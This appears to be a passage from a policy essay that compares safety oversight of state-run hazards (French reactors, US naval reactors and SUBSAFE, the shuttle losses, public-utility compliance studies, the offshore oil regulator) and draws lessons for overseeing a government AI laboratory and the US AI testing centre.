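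To limit this danger, the committee text of the Assemblée nationale required that different people be responsible for an expert assessment and the decision based on it. But ANCCLI (2024), the federation of local commissions, objected that the bill left much of the detail on transparency to the authority's internal rules. In June 2026 the federation joined the ASNR in praising the 2006 law on its twentieth anniversary, so relations have survived. A better test will come when the ASNR's experts want to stop a reactor that the government badly needs.

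### What made it possible to stop the state's reactors

Konisky and Teodoro's theory predicts that regulators will be lenient with public bodies, partly because they can seldom threaten to close them. But EDF had more than fifty reactors, so ASN could refuse to let one or five of them restart while the rest kept running. An idle reactor meant lost electricity even under state ownership, whereas a fine would only have moved money from one part of the state to another. A regulator overseeing a state laboratory with one leading AI system would need similar powers short of closure, such as the right to block a new version or a particular use.

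State ownership may even have made the shutdowns easier. After its huge loss in 2022, EDF kept operating, and the government spent nearly €10 billion buying out the other shareholders. A private company might have faced bankruptcy, and a regulator might have hesitated to risk that, as the NRC hesitated over a much smaller loss at Davis-Besse.

The country also has to be able to manage without the reactors. ASN had warned since 2013 that France needed enough spare generating capacity to cope with losing several reactors at once, because reactors built to the same design tend to share the same faults. France did not build that capacity, and got through the winter of 2022 with imports, energy saving and mild weather. If many public services came to depend on a single state-built AI model, a serious fault in it would cause the same problem, and no neighbouring country could supply a replacement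 at short notice.

These protections cover only civilian plants. The 2006 law exempts nuclear sites used for defence from ASN's control and from most of the law's rules on public information. A separate official, who reports to ministers, oversees their safety. If a French government built frontier AI as a military project and followed this precedent, it would probably give oversight to a similar official rather than to a regulator like ASN, which stopped EDF's reactors.

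## The US Navy and NASA as judges of their own safety

Naval Reactors, the office that designs the reactors on American warships, also writes their safety rules and decides whether they may run. No outside agency licenses them. The office reports no reactor accident since the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. NASA judged the safety of its own space shuttles in much the same way, and lost two of them, each with seven people aboard. Both are state bodies that regulate themselves, as the AEC did at its weapons plants, so state ownership and self-regulation alone cannot explain why their records differ.

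### One office for the Navy's reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, built up the reactor programme from 1948 and ran it until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so he could make a request on behalf of one and approve it on behalf of the other. His successors have kept both roles, though the Department of Energy has replaced the AEC.

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 working reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation by December 2024. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, a later article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, puts the total above 7,700. By the AEC consultants' method, that many reactor-years without an accident would give 95 percent confidence that the chance of an accident is below about one in 2,600 per reactor-year, compared with one in 1,500 for American power reactors. But naval reactors are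 much smaller and spend long periods shut down in port, and the Navy itself decides what counts as an accident.

Supporters also cite the distance travelled. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports 179 million miles travelled safely on nuclear power. Distance is a poor measure of safety, because the shuttles had covered some 420 million miles when NASA lost the second one. The shuttle figure comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated that loss and studied the Navy for lessons.

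The board noted the breadth of the office's responsibility. Naval Reactors handles design, construction, training, maintenance and disposal, which its director, Houston (2025), called "cradle-to-grave responsibilities". It therefore can't blame another designer when a part fails. The fleet runs the ships from day to day, but within limits that Naval Reactors sets, and a captain who wants more from a reactor can't change them.

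The director serves for eight years, far longer than most admirals stay in one job, so a director who approves a shortcut is likely to be in charge when the consequences appear. President Reagan set the term by executive order in 1982, and Congress later made it permanent. Presidents can still move a director early, as when Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, to become head of the Navy.

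Rickover also wanted people who understood the machinery. Idaho National Laboratory recounts that safety had to come from near-perfect parts and well-trained operators, because a submarine's crew cannot escape a reactor accident. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied. His engineers checked contractors' work in detail, and the office still records the reason for every technical requirement, so anyone who wants to relax one can see why it exists.

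Ships' captains and the office's representatives in shipyards wrote directly to Rickover, so bad news did not have to pass through their other superiors. The Columbia board found that the office's leaders still encouraged dissent, and that when nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for its weaknesses themselves. Since 1996 the office had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

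### The Army's reactor in Idaho

The Army also had a reactor programme that worked without an outside licence. Its SL-1 reactor, in Idaho, was a prototype for powering remote Arctic radar stations. On 3 January 1961 three servicemen were reconnecting its control rods after a shutdown. They needed to lift the central rod about four inches, but one of them raised it about twenty. Withdrawing that single rod was enough to start a runaway chain reaction. Within a few thousandths of a second, the power reached several thousand times what the reactor was designed for. Steam drove the water upwards with such force that the whole vessel jumped about nine feet, and all three men died.

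Nobody knows why he lifted the rod so far, although one explanation is that it stuck and then came free. In the last weeks of operation, the rods had stuck on about 13 percent of attempts to move them. Strips of neutron absorber in the core were also crumbling, which made the reactor harder to keep shut down.

Several organisations could have acted on these faults, but none of them stopped the reactor. Argonne National Laboratory had designed it, the AEC owned it, Combustion Engineering ran it, and the Army supplied the crew. Naval Reactors had the same parent agency and was also exempt from licensing, but one office there would have been accountable for the sticking rods. A single accident at an experimental reactor cannot prove that divided responsibility was the cause, since the design left little room for error.

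### SUBSAFE and the loss of the Thresher

Naval Reactors is responsible only for a submarine's nuclear plant. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people aboard, 112 crew and 17 civilians (Eccles 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*). Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room, and that spray had damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. The crew then tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

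Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. Shipyard inspectors had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship, and found 14 percent below standard. The Navy sent the submarine to sea even though, at that rate, more than 400 of the joints would be substandard.

Two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep submarines from flooding and to let them surface if they did. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until it had recertified the vessel. SUBSAFE does not cover reactors, weapons or most fires, which keeps its list of critical parts short enough for inspectors to check thoroughly.

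The US Navy splits authority over a submarine among three offices. The programme manager looks after cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides which departures from them are safe. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that this was his office's job. A safety and quality office checks that the work meets the requirements. Suppose a valve is slightly weaker than specified, and replacing it would take six weeks. The manager may ask to keep it, but has to accept the delay unless both the technical authority and the safety office agree.

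SUBSAFE also requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. To certify a welded joint, the shipyard needs records of the metal, the welder's qualifications and the inspection results, and cannot rely on the welder's assurance that the joint is sound.

Duryea's *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture* describes how local Navy offices inspect and audit the work, headquarters conducts its own audits, and field staff audit headquarters. Some audits cover a particular submarine, which must pass before it can begin sea trials. Others examine a shipyard's policies and everyday practices, since a yard with poor ones could still produce one good submarine.

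The record since then is good. KALW (2023), a radio station, reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents before Thresher and only one afterwards, in 1968. That submarine, the Scorpion, had not been through SUBSAFE. According to Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first fifty years. In 2005 the USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed and one sailor died, but the crew brought the submarine to the surface. SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of the improvement, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines from the first decades of the twentieth century. In 2012 a shipyard worker deliberately set a fire that damaged the USS Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped it, but SUBSAFE didn't cover fires of that kind.

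The programme has also had lapses. In the mid-1980s a group of senior engineers found that past success had made people complacent and that some treated requirements as goals. The Navy had just set up a more independent safety office, and it tightened the programme further after Challenger. A more serious failure lasted from 1985 to 2017. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State, falsified strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. Auditors were checking invented records, as at the Creusot forge in France, and one of Thomas's colleagues discovered the fraud.

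### Challenger

NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would fly often and cheaply. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned fifteen for 1986. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the design assumed that hot gas would never reach them. Engineers found damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. As more shuttles returned with damaged seals, managers began to treat the damage as normal and reason that the joint could tolerate it. In 1985 a NASA manager imposed a formal restriction on launches because of the problem, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last.

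The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold because stiff rubber makes a poor seal. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". In her account, as summarised in a NASA history volume, ambitious goals and scarce money replaced the technical culture of the Moon landings with a "culture of production". She argued that managers were mostly following NASA's rules, which allowed them to approve a growing risk one small step at a time. The presidential inquiry, led by William Rogers, put more weight on schedule pressure and bad communication. The two explanations are compatible, but Vaughan's is more worrying for anyone designing a regulator,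 because it implies that punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the accident.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail. Working engineers put the chance at around one in 100 per flight, and managers put it at one in 100,000. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### Columbia

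The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes it checked, with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the centres where the work was done still depended on the shuttle programme for money. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and a review team again found the safety organisation insufficiently independent in 1999. In 2002 a task force proposed that NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body each hold a "key" to every launch, so that the safety body could stop a launch.

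By then the programme was in effect buying safety work from the people who judged it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a programme's budget affected how much safety support it could get. The shuttle's programme manager had a safety staff of one. Another official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process, and had to independently assess his own activities.

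NASA had also waived its requirements for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed shuttle items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

Foam insulation had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft since the first flights. Managers came to see this as a maintenance problem because every shuttle it struck had landed safely. Those landings were weak evidence of safety. If foam had a 1 percent chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still be about a one in three chance (0.99¹¹¹) of completing 111 flights without such a loss.

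In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a shuttle's booster. NASA launched the next shuttle without finding out why the foam had come loose. It was under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and a long delay would have ruined the timetable. The manager who later chaired the team overseeing Columbia's flight admitted in an e-mail that the reasoning behind the decision to launch had been "lousy".

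Foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused to request them, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without images that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model meant for debris 400 times smaller than the piece that hit the wing. The safety staff at the meetings said little. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle disintegrated. The accident investigation board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early.

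### The board's comparison with the Navy

NASA was already studying the Navy's methods when it lost the shuttle Columbia. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) dates the joint project to August 2002. The team issued its first findings about SUBSAFE on 20 December, less than four weeks before Columbia's launch.

The board thought the most important difference was who could waive a technical requirement:

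| | SUBSAFE | Space shuttle in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Manages cost and schedule | Programme manager | Shuttle programme |
| Sets technical requirements | Separate technical authority | Shuttle programme |
| Approves waivers | Technical authority and safety office | Shuttle programme |
| Checks compliance | Separate safety and quality office | Safety staff largely funded by the programme |

The board noted that at Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, rather than a separate group of overseers. It did not recommend simply adding more safety inspectors. The Navy leaves safety with these engineers but relieves them of responsibility for cost and schedule, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about careful work that an employer cannot separate from the main job.

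The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The board credited the checks for the difference, but the Air Force and commercial launches may have used different rockets and payloads. The shuttle had failed on two of 113 flights, or 1.8 percent, a lower rate than either, so failure rates alone do not show that NASA was worse at managing risk than the organisations the board admired. NASA's own records are better evidence, because they show that it knew about the problems with the O-rings and the foam and kept flying.

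The board asked for an independent technical engineering authority inside NASA. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, expected schedule and cost pressures to return within about a year and a half, according to SpaceNews, and did not want safety to depend on senior managers stepping in at the last moment.

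### NASA after 2003

NASA set up an engineering and safety centre in late 2003 to run its own tests and analyses for any programme. The agency then created a technical authority, which it reorganised in 2006 into separate lines for engineering, safety and health, funded from outside the programmes. Staff in these lines could appeal a decision up to NASA's administrator.

The new arrangement faced a test that June, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, and NASA lost no more shuttles before retiring the fleet. Unlike the engineers in 2003, the objectors could state their case openly, but one person still had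 the final say over both safety and schedule.

NASA also has outside advisers. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Since the Columbia accident, the panel has had to report annually on NASA's safety culture and its compliance with the accident board's recommendations, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*. Like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the panel can make recommendations but has no power to stop work.

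In February 2026, NASA acknowledged that the panel's report for 2025 listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Much of the criticism concerned Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and NASA paid to use. On its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, five thrusters failed near the space station and the crew temporarily lost some control. NASA did not declare a mishap. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's finding that not declaring one "weakened the institutional learning process" and spread responsibility for safety too thinly. The panel also blamed contracts that treated an unproven spacecraft as a purchased service, which discouraged NASA from asserting its responsibility for the crew.

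Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. Boeing's capsule will not carry astronauts again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). Isaacman is also moving contractors' jobs back into government to rebuild NASA's expertise. However, the panel expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest size since 1960.

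The panel had also concluded that NASA could not safely carry out Artemis III, then its first planned Moon landing in more than fifty years. Isaacman turned the mission into a practice flight in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV, in 2028. The panel praised that change in October 2026, but Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reports that the panel will formally ask NASA to re-examine Artemis IV as well. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing test, which does not have to include taking off again. Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China gets there. He has already taken the panel's advice once, which delayed the landing, and a second delay could mean missing both deadlines.

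### How far the Navy's success carries over

Naval Reactors regulates itself when it judges its own designs, but it acts more like a separate regulator towards the fleet. It gets little credit for a successful patrol, and a reactor accident could ruin it. By the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's count, American nuclear warships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and a serious release of radioactivity could close many of those ports to them. Naval Reactors would therefore suffer much more of the harm from an accident than the invented agency in the worked example. The sailors who run its reactors also live a short walk from them.

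Secrecy makes the record hard to check. The Navy classifies its reactor designs, and Congress excluded them from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's oversight. The NRC and its advisory committee have reviewed designs, but only as advisers. Even the published reports come from the programme itself. Three of its staff prepared the latest account of workers' radiation doses at its land sites, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), and its director approved it. Congress's auditors did examine those sites in 1991 and judged their safety practices adequate.

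Some failures have become public. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a site that trained reactor operators, where the cheating had gone unnoticed for at least seven years. The Navy would struggle to hide a large release of radioactivity from its crews and foreign ports, so its claim to have had no reactor accident is credible. Outsiders have much less basis for judging how often it has come close to one.

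The Navy also had a technology it could master gradually. Nearly all its reactors have been of one basic type, cooled by pressurised water. When it tried liquid sodium in the submarine Seawolf, the plant leaked, and Rickover had it replaced with a water-cooled one. The Navy had many ships and could usually wait for one of them, whereas NASA had only a few shuttles and a space station that depended on them. But the Navy was sometimes rushed too. It commissioned 41 nuclear missile submarines between 1959 and 1967, and the Thresher inspection shows that its shipyards were also under pressure.

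The Soviet Navy's accidents show that a familiar type of reactor and military secrecy are not enough to make a fleet safe. Most of its nuclear submarines also used pressurised-water reactors. In 1961 a cooling failure aboard the K-19 exposed the crew to radiation that killed eight men within weeks. In 1985 workers refuelling another submarine near Vladivostok lifted the reactor's lid and control rods too far, much as at SL-1, and the explosion killed ten. The Soviet Union accepted poor workmanship as it tried to catch up with the American fleet, so its record supports the view that the American Navy's standards mattered.

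Those standards partly reflected Rickover's unusual power and temperament. He stayed for over three decades, partly because Congress protected him from admirals who wanted him gone. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines under his supervision. But the system has outlasted him. Seven directors have followed him since 1982 without a reported reactor accident.

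The Navy's approach has been harder to reproduce elsewhere. At the Atomic Energy Commission, Milton Shaw's use of Admiral Rickover's naval reactor standards helped delay tests of emergency cooling. NASA copied the Navy's separate technical authority, but two decades later its advisers still found responsibility for safety unclear.

The founding law of a state AI laboratory could include the same eight-year term, separate budget and control over waivers. But the laboratory would have less time to learn from each design, because AI developers replace their leading models within months, while a class of submarines serves for decades. Its technical authority would often have to judge a new system before anyone had much experience with the previous one.

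## Whether government-owned plants break safety rules more often

Case histories can mislead because people choose them for how they ended. Investigators from around the world studied Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles, but hardly anyone studies a city power station that has obeyed the law for forty years. Carrigan connects this to the psychological finding that people overestimate how common something is when examples are easy to remember. Well-known successes can mislead for the same reason, since admirers of the Navy's reactors chose them for their record. To learn whether state ownership makes plants less safe, researchers also have to count the state plants that had no trouble and the private plants that did.

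### Air pollution and drinking water

Konisky and Teodoro compared how often government-owned and private plants violated two American laws that apply to both. The Clean Air Act limits what plants may emit. The Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants in tap water and requires utilities to test for them.

The study's air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. Its drinking water data covered the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 percent of them. The study used these industries because their public and private facilities, such as hospitals, do much the same work. Comparing a city incinerator with a company's aluminium smelter would have confused the effect of ownership with that of plant type.

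They then estimated the effect of ownership while controlling for other differences. For air pollution, these included whether the facility was a major polluter, its earlier violations and inspections, the state and year, and the county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. For water, they also controlled for the utility's size, age and water source.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
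|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air law in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| "High-priority" breach of the air law | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

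The differences in compliance are consistent but small. In an average year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air law in some way, and public ownership raised that rate by about one percentage point.

The largest gap was in monitoring violations, which include failing to take water samples, analyse them properly or report problems on time. Konisky and Teodoro think these violations are better evidence of poor management than contaminated water is, because contamination may come from a dirty river that supplies the utility. The regulator of a state AI laboratory would similarly depend on the laboratory to run required tests and report the results.

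The evidence on penalties is weaker because only the gap in fines is too large to attribute to chance. Konisky and Teodoro still count the other two gaps as support, since their data cover almost every facility and so have little sampling error. But chance also affects which violations come up in a given year, so the water result is only a hint.

There are other reasons for caution. When the researchers repeated the air-pollution analysis for every type of large facility, public ones still broke the law more often, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Public hospitals may also have less money because they often treat patients whom others turn away, and county income is a poor measure of a hospital's own budget. Local governments owned most of the public facilities. The federal government, the most likely owner of an American AI laboratory, had only 15 of the power plants,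 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities.

In an earlier study of American water systems, published in 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results contain several differences by ownership, and that these broadly agree with their own results, allowing for the different methods.

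### Why fines work poorly on governments

Some invented numbers illustrate Konisky and Teodoro's explanation. Suppose a water utility needs a filter that costs $900,000. A private utility that goes without it has a 50 percent chance of being fined $1 million and losing another $1 million in share value and business. Its expected loss of $1 million exceeds the price of the filter, so it buys the filter.

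Obeying the law costs a city utility the same amount, but its managers must also persuade politicians to raise water bills. Suppose they dislike this as much as losing another $300,000, which brings the cost of obeying to $1.2 million. They have only a 40 percent chance of being fined and no customers or shareholders to lose, so their expected loss from breaking the law is $400,000. The fine would have to triple for that loss to match the cost of obeying, and the people who drink the water would pay the fine.

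The regulator may be reluctant to penalise the agency because it needs the agency's services or sympathises with its managers as fellow public servants. There is also the risk that politicians will overturn the penalty. Earlier research also found that courts impose lower civil penalties on government violators.

The data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Public plants might break more rules because they lack money or skilled staff. If so, bigger fines would make the problem worse. Konisky and Teodoro therefore list subsidies as a possible remedy, along with tougher enforcement and privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study.

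The power plants, hospitals and utilities all had a regulator outside the body that ran them. Separating the two therefore did not remove the gap in compliance between public and private owners, although the gap was small enough for a determined regulator to overcome, as the French regulator did with EDF.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. A 2003 study of Chinese factories, led by Hua Wang, found that state-owned firms had more bargaining power than private ones over the pollution charges they owed. But China's large state coal mines had far fewer deaths per tonne in the early 2000s than its small township and village mines. The state mines were also bigger and better equipped, and many of the small ones were illegal, so ownership probably explains only part of the difference.

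### Reactors that moved to competitive markets

The safety case for state ownership rests partly on the idea that profit leads companies to neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested a version of this idea on American reactors. For decades, state commissions had set the prices most reactor owners could charge, and most of these owners had only one or two reactors (Davis and Wolfram, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, 2011). From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities then sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices.

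Hausman's study does not compare state owners with private ones. "Public utilities" here means companies whose prices the government regulates, and the sales generally moved reactors from one kind of private owner to another.

She compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same years at reactors they kept. For example, if yearly safety problems fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, she would estimate that the sales prevented two problems a year. The comparison removes the effect of anything that improved all reactors equally, such as better training across the industry.

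Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors produced more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), an article for general readers, she says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. Owners in such a market can no longer count on regulated prices to cover the cost of a shutdown.

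So a stronger profit motive does not always harm safety. But the sales may also have helped because many of the buyers ran several reactors and had more experience than the sellers. And the NRC could shut down any of these plants, so their owners had much more to gain from caution than an AI company that can release a risky system without permission and earn money from it straight away.

### Agencies with more than one mission

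Carrigan's 2017 book *Structured to Fail?* compares government agencies rather than plants. It uses ratings that White House budget officials under President George W. Bush gave to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan combined the ratings of 1,062 programmes to score 144 agencies from 0 to 100 on how well they met their goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
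|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other missions | 38 | 47.9 |

The budget officials gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation, and agencies also differ in their funding. When Carrigan held reputation and funding constant, regulators with other missions still scored about 9.5 points lower than those without. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the further problem that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while ruining the industry it regulated.

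The mixed agencies did about equally badly at both kinds of work, averaging 49 for their regulatory programmes and 48 for the others, although critics of dual mandates usually expect an agency to sacrifice safety for its other mission. Confusion about goals may be part of the reason. In staff surveys, 29 percent of their employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent at the other agencies. Carrigan found that this confusion explained only some of the gap in performance, and he also blames the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of work.

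### The offshore oil agency

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which both leased out and policed offshore oil fields. Interior Secretary James Watt created the agency in 1982. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased, killed eleven workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. Many critics argued that an agency collecting money from drilling could not police it.

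The agency's scandals seemed to confirm this. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted meals, parties and trips from oil companies. But *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) recounts Carrigan's finding that most of the misconduct took place in the revenue unit, which was separate from the staff who regulated drilling. His view is harder to reconcile with a May 2010 report that staff at a Louisiana office overseeing drilling had accepted lunches and hunting trips from the companies. One of them explained that inspectors and oil workers had grown up in the same towns, a connection that reorganising the agency in Washington would not change.

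Carrigan concludes that collecting revenue weakened safety regulation much less than most people believe. Watt had combined leasing and safety regulation in one division because two separate agencies had coordinated them badly. However, the combined division could favour drilling over safety when politicians and the public wanted more oil. Congress encouraged deepwater drilling in 1995 by reducing what companies owed the government on the oil. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same political pressure, but without leases of its own to sell.

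After the spill, the government split the MMS into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. If Carrigan is right, merging leasing with safety restores a more harmful combination than the one the order prevents.

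The order defends the merger by saying that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. Carrigan's work on coordination somewhat supports that argument. The order also attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to the companies' failures, not to how the government had organised the MMS. But the national commission that investigated the spill also found many faults in the agency's regulation.

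*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the regulators after the 2010 spill have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that senior Democrats have asked Congress's auditors to examine whether the merger removes the "firewall" between development and safety. Saving Seafood (2026) reported in April that the offshore workforce had already fallen from 1,500 under President Biden to about 1,000.

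In August the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). Later that month the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton cemented the well that blew out in 2010. The permanent director has until April 2027 to settle the agency's structure and until July to report on its inspections, so the merger's effect on safety is not yet known.

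### From routine violations to disasters

Routine violations can reveal habits that also cause disasters. A manager who skips water tests may skip other checks. The Navy's inspectors had found faulty pipe joints on the Thresher before it sank. Carrigan expects an agency that regulates poorly to have more disasters caused by lax regulation, but not more unforeseeable ones.

Some measures of everyday safety are only weakly related to the risk of the worst accidents. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives were aboard to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Preventing falls and crushed fingers takes different skills from controlling the pressure in a well. An AI laboratory could file every report on time and still misjudge what its newest system can do.

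Researchers can hardly ever test directly whether state ownership makes disasters more likely, because disasters are too rare. Suppose a private plant has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, and state ownership raises that chance by 20 percent, as it did for serious air violations. To have even a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of confidence, researchers would need more than 200,000 plant-years of records for each kind of owner. Those records would include more than 400 disasters. American power reactors have run for only about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. Missed tests and late reports are weaker evidence of danger, but a regulator can collect them before a disaster happens.

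## The US government as tester, customer and possible part-owner of AI companies

The US government gets much of its evidence about the safety of frontier AI through voluntary agreements with developers. It also buys from those companies, wants them to stay ahead of their Chinese rivals, and has considered taking shares in them.

### A testing centre that also promotes the industry

The main civilian tester is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The tester began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation" and promised that it would "evaluate and enhance" American AI. The government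 has since replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It helps write voluntary standards and looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help the United States dominate international standards.

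If the centre found that an American model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the finding would give European regulators a reason to restrict the model. The centre might then have to argue against the restriction. But the centre does not have a full dual mandate like the AEC's, because it has no regulatory power. It cannot fine a developer or stop a release, and a developer that dislikes its tests can stop cooperating.

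Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the centre test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine (2026), and the centre renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. The centre still does safety work alongside its promotional duties. NIST lists new guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and published assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The centre also helps test AI for federal purchasing. This combination of roles may even help safety, since a buyer has good reason to look for faults.

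### Early access under a secret rulebook

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on access to new models. Under the order, developers may give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

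The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count. Part of the NSA's job is to break into foreign computers, so the abilities that make a model dangerous could also make it useful to the agency. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency helps design the reviews, but it must also help hospitals, banks and utilities get the same models to defend themselves.

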